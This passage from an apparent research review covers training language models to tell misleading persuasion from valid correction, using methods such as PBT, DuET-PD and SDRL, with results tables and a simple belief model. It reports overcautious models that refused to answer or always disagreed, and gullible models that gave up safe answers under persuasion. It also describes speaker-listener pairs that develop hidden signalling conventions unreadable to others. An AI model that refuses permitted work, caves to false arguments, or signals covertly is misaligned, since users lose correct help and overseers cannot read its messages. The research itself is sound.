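In the paper's example, the question asked is who is the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. The listener has correctly answered Shirley Bassey, and the persuader proposes Paul McCartney. If the listener keeps its answer, its reply scores 1 for itself and 2 for its continuations, a total of 3. If the listener accepts McCartney, the discussion ends on a wrong answer and the reply scores 0. The first reply becomes the preferred one of a pair. If the listener had started with McCartney and the persuader had proposed Bassey, the preferred reply would have been to accept the persuader's answer.

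The researchers trained models to imitate the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They used equal numbers of pairs that reward resistance and pairs that reward acceptance. For comparison, they trained other models on only one kind. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, in per cent, are:

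| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 73.1 → 40.1 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Acceptance only | 85.8 | 65.2 → 55.7 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resistance only | 15.1 | 43.9 → 43.5 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both (PBT) | 22.7 | 73.2 → 73.4 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

One-sided training overcorrects because a model can satisfy it without judging the arguments. If every preferred reply resists, for example, the model can always disagree. Some resistance-only runs even produced a model that refused to answer questions, which helps explain the low accuracy in that row. With balanced data, always resisting and always accepting are each wrong half the time, so the model has to learn when to do each. If we assume that the model adopted the speaker's alternative whenever it gave up a right answer, PBT raised its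 discernment, a − b, from 0.16 to 0.49.

PBT also reduced the effect of speaking order. A 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model each answered trivia questions independently, then discussed them. The model that had answered first also spoke first in the discussion, so it was the first to read its partner's answer and risk changing its mind. Before training, the pair's accuracy after discussion averaged about 75% when the small model went first and 69% when the large one did. After the large model was trained with PBT, the averages were 75% and 73%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' measure of the order effect, which compares it with the difference between the two models' accuracies alone, fell from 82.1% to 17.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions not covered in training, the difference between the two orders fell from 5.3 points to 0.8.

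The trained model seems to rely on what it already knows. The probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter PBT model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict correctly, in 96% of cases, whether it would switch. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. This reliance on prior knowledge may explain why PBT improved both measures on trivia, which reasoning cannot settle, since the model often recognised the right answer even when it had failed to produce it. Relying on prior knowledge would help less in a hidden profile, where the right option looks worse until participants share their private facts, and it does not protect against invented evidence for a plausible answer.

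### Gullible and stubborn models

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* introduces DuET-PD, a test for the same two errors. It calls a model gullible if it gives up right answers under misleading arguments and stubborn if it rejects valid corrections. Across nine models, three turns of persuasion on MMLU-Pro overturned 79.3% of right answers and corrected 93.2% of wrong ones. On SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions in which the right option is the safe one, persuasion overturned 52.2% of right answers and corrected 54.2% of wrong ones. Newer models were not always better. On the safety questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 94.2% of its right answers, compared with 80.6% for Llama-3-8B.

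They then tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt that urged caution, with DPO on examples of resistance, and with Holistic DPO, which adds examples of accepting corrections. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two rates. This is only a rough measure of discernment, because one rate comes from questions the model first got wrong and the other from questions it first got right.

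| Test and method | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, no change | 98.74 | 96.65 | 2.09 |
| MMLU-Pro, cautious prompt | 98.60 | 94.77 | 3.83 |
| MMLU-Pro, resistance only | 14.35 | 6.57 | 7.78 |
| MMLU-Pro, Holistic DPO | 89.44 | 73.54 | 15.90 |
| SALAD-Bench, no change | 71.65 | 94.16 | −22.51 |
| SALAD-Bench, cautious prompt | 87.34 | 81.05 | 6.29 |
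| SALAD-Bench, resistance only | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| SALAD-Bench, Holistic DPO | 70.33 | 13.98 | 56.35 |

The unchanged model is close to the credulous listener on MMLU-Pro. It is worse than credulous on the safety questions, since a persuasion reward computed from its responses would tend to favour unsafe answers. Holistic DPO largely fixed the safety problem but left the model gullible on MMLU-Pro, where it still abandoned almost three quarters of its correct answers. The model answered only 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly on its own, so it often had little knowledge to judge an argument with.

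This kind of training also does not work equally well on every model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to resist persuasion that had previously worked on them. Resistance reached 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 35.7% to 79.3% for Mistral 7B, but it stayed below 14% for Llama models. They measured only resistance, so some of the improvement could come from models resisting good arguments as well as bad ones.

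### Learning to compare rival solutions

Reinforcement learning can teach the same skill without examples of ideal replies. In Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), by Liu and colleagues, the model compares two answers, which the trainer chooses in one of two ways. One version of the method picks them at random. The other takes one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, so the two answers always differ. It also shuffles their order, because the most common answer is usually right and the model could otherwise learn to choose by position.

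The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for groups of five agents, before and after one round of discussion. The ordinary method is DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the SDRL models learned from pairs with different answers.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote → after discussion | SDRL: vote → after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
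| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

SDRL requires extra computation, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained with it for only 125 steps reached 55.8 after discussion, compared with 52.9 after 200 steps of ordinary training. Most of SDRL's advantage in discussion came from accepting corrections. After one round, agents trained with SDRL had changed 9.4% of answers from wrong to right and 2.2% from right to wrong, compared with 5.3% and 3.3% for agents with ordinary training.

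A simple model of belief explains why listening to peers isn't enough. Suppose an agent's belief rests on 10 units of evidence, 6 of them for the right answer, so its belief is 0.6. Four peers with the same belief each add one unit for the answer they give. On average, 2.4 of these units support the right answer, and the agent's belief stays at 8.4/14 = 0.6. Now let the agent also examine the arguments and add 6 units of its own. If it allocated them according to its existing belief, 3.6 would go to the right answer. If its examination puts 5.1 there, the belief rises to 13.5/20 = 0.675. In general,

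expected belief after = belief before + δ ÷ total evidence after

where δ is the extra weight that the agent's own examination gives the right answer, here 5.1 − 3.6 = 1.5. SDRL aims to increase δ. The benefit of each further round shrinks as the total evidence grows. The agents also come to agree because they read the same messages, which makes a vote less informative. If the correlation between five agents' answers is 0.5, their vote is worth about as much as that of 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent agents.

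Even with SDRL, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell slightly after discussion. In one case, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which is 2k + 2. A longer response went on to identify the coefficient of k and answered 2, and more agents adopted this mistake as the discussion continued. Wrong responses were longer on average than right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the wrong ones therefore dominated what the agents read. A speaker whose reward depended on such a listener could learn to write at length, as the critics in Kenton and colleagues' debates did.

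Rewarding listeners for right answers doesn't always make them more discerning. Song and colleagues used GRPO to train models that saw the answers of scripted peers and a record of earlier rounds. Their best version averaged 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% with peers. It was the most accurate of the methods they tried, but they conclude that it was less robust to social influence than the untrained models. This may be because the peers mainly offered answers, whereas SDRL gives the model complete solutions that it can check.

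### Training the speaker and listener together

A trainer could improve the listener first and then freeze it, but a speaker that keeps learning may find weaknesses that the listener's training missed. Training both together lets the listener keep learning to ignore bad advice, which is one of the two conditions behind the social influence reward. The α bonuses in MAPoRL serve a similar purpose by rewarding agents for revising their own answers correctly.

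However, if a listener cannot tell right arguments from wrong ones, its only defence is to follow all of them less often, which lowers both a and b. This reduces the speaker's reward for honesty as well as for deception. The listener needs its own knowledge, calculation or source before joint training can widen the gap between a and b.

Joint training can also widen that gap undesirably. Suppose a speaker happens to end its messages with a certain word more often when it is right. A listener that learns this pattern will trust those messages more, and the speaker will get more reward by using the word consistently. The pair becomes more accurate, but the arguments are no better, and another listener would not treat the word as a sign of correctness. A speaker rewarded only for persuasion could then start using it for wrong answers too. The silent crewmates in Among Us developed a similar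 convention.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) illustrates how a convention can become established. A speaker chooses a symbol for an item, and a listener must identify the item. The speaker becomes more likely to use that symbol again if the listener succeeds, and does not change if the listener fails. The listener learns to interpret the symbol and to use it the same way when it speaks, so any symbol can spread, whatever it meant before.

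When agents start with ordinary language, the meanings of their words can shift during training, which researchers call semantic drift. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a fixed listener largely prevents drift because it still interprets words as it was originally trained to, although a speaker can learn to exploit oddities in its behaviour. As a compromise, Sarkar and colleagues include one frozen listener among crewmates that keep learning, which limits drift while letting most listeners adapt.

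Some conventions are harmless. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models for repeated games in which a speaker describes an image so that a listener can pick it out. The models were rewarded for success and for short messages, and they developed abbreviations that human listeners could still follow. Rewarding brevity alone led to messages that listeners often misunderstood.

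SDRL gives a model little incentive to develop a private code, even though the same weights write the first answers and later read them. The trainer rewards each first answer only for being right, so a hidden signal to the later reader would not increase the reward. SDRL training also helped in a mixed group of two models that had never trained together. After discussion, three Qwen3-4B and two Qwen2.5-3B agents averaged 55.4 when all five had SDRL training, compared with 52.4 after ordinary training.
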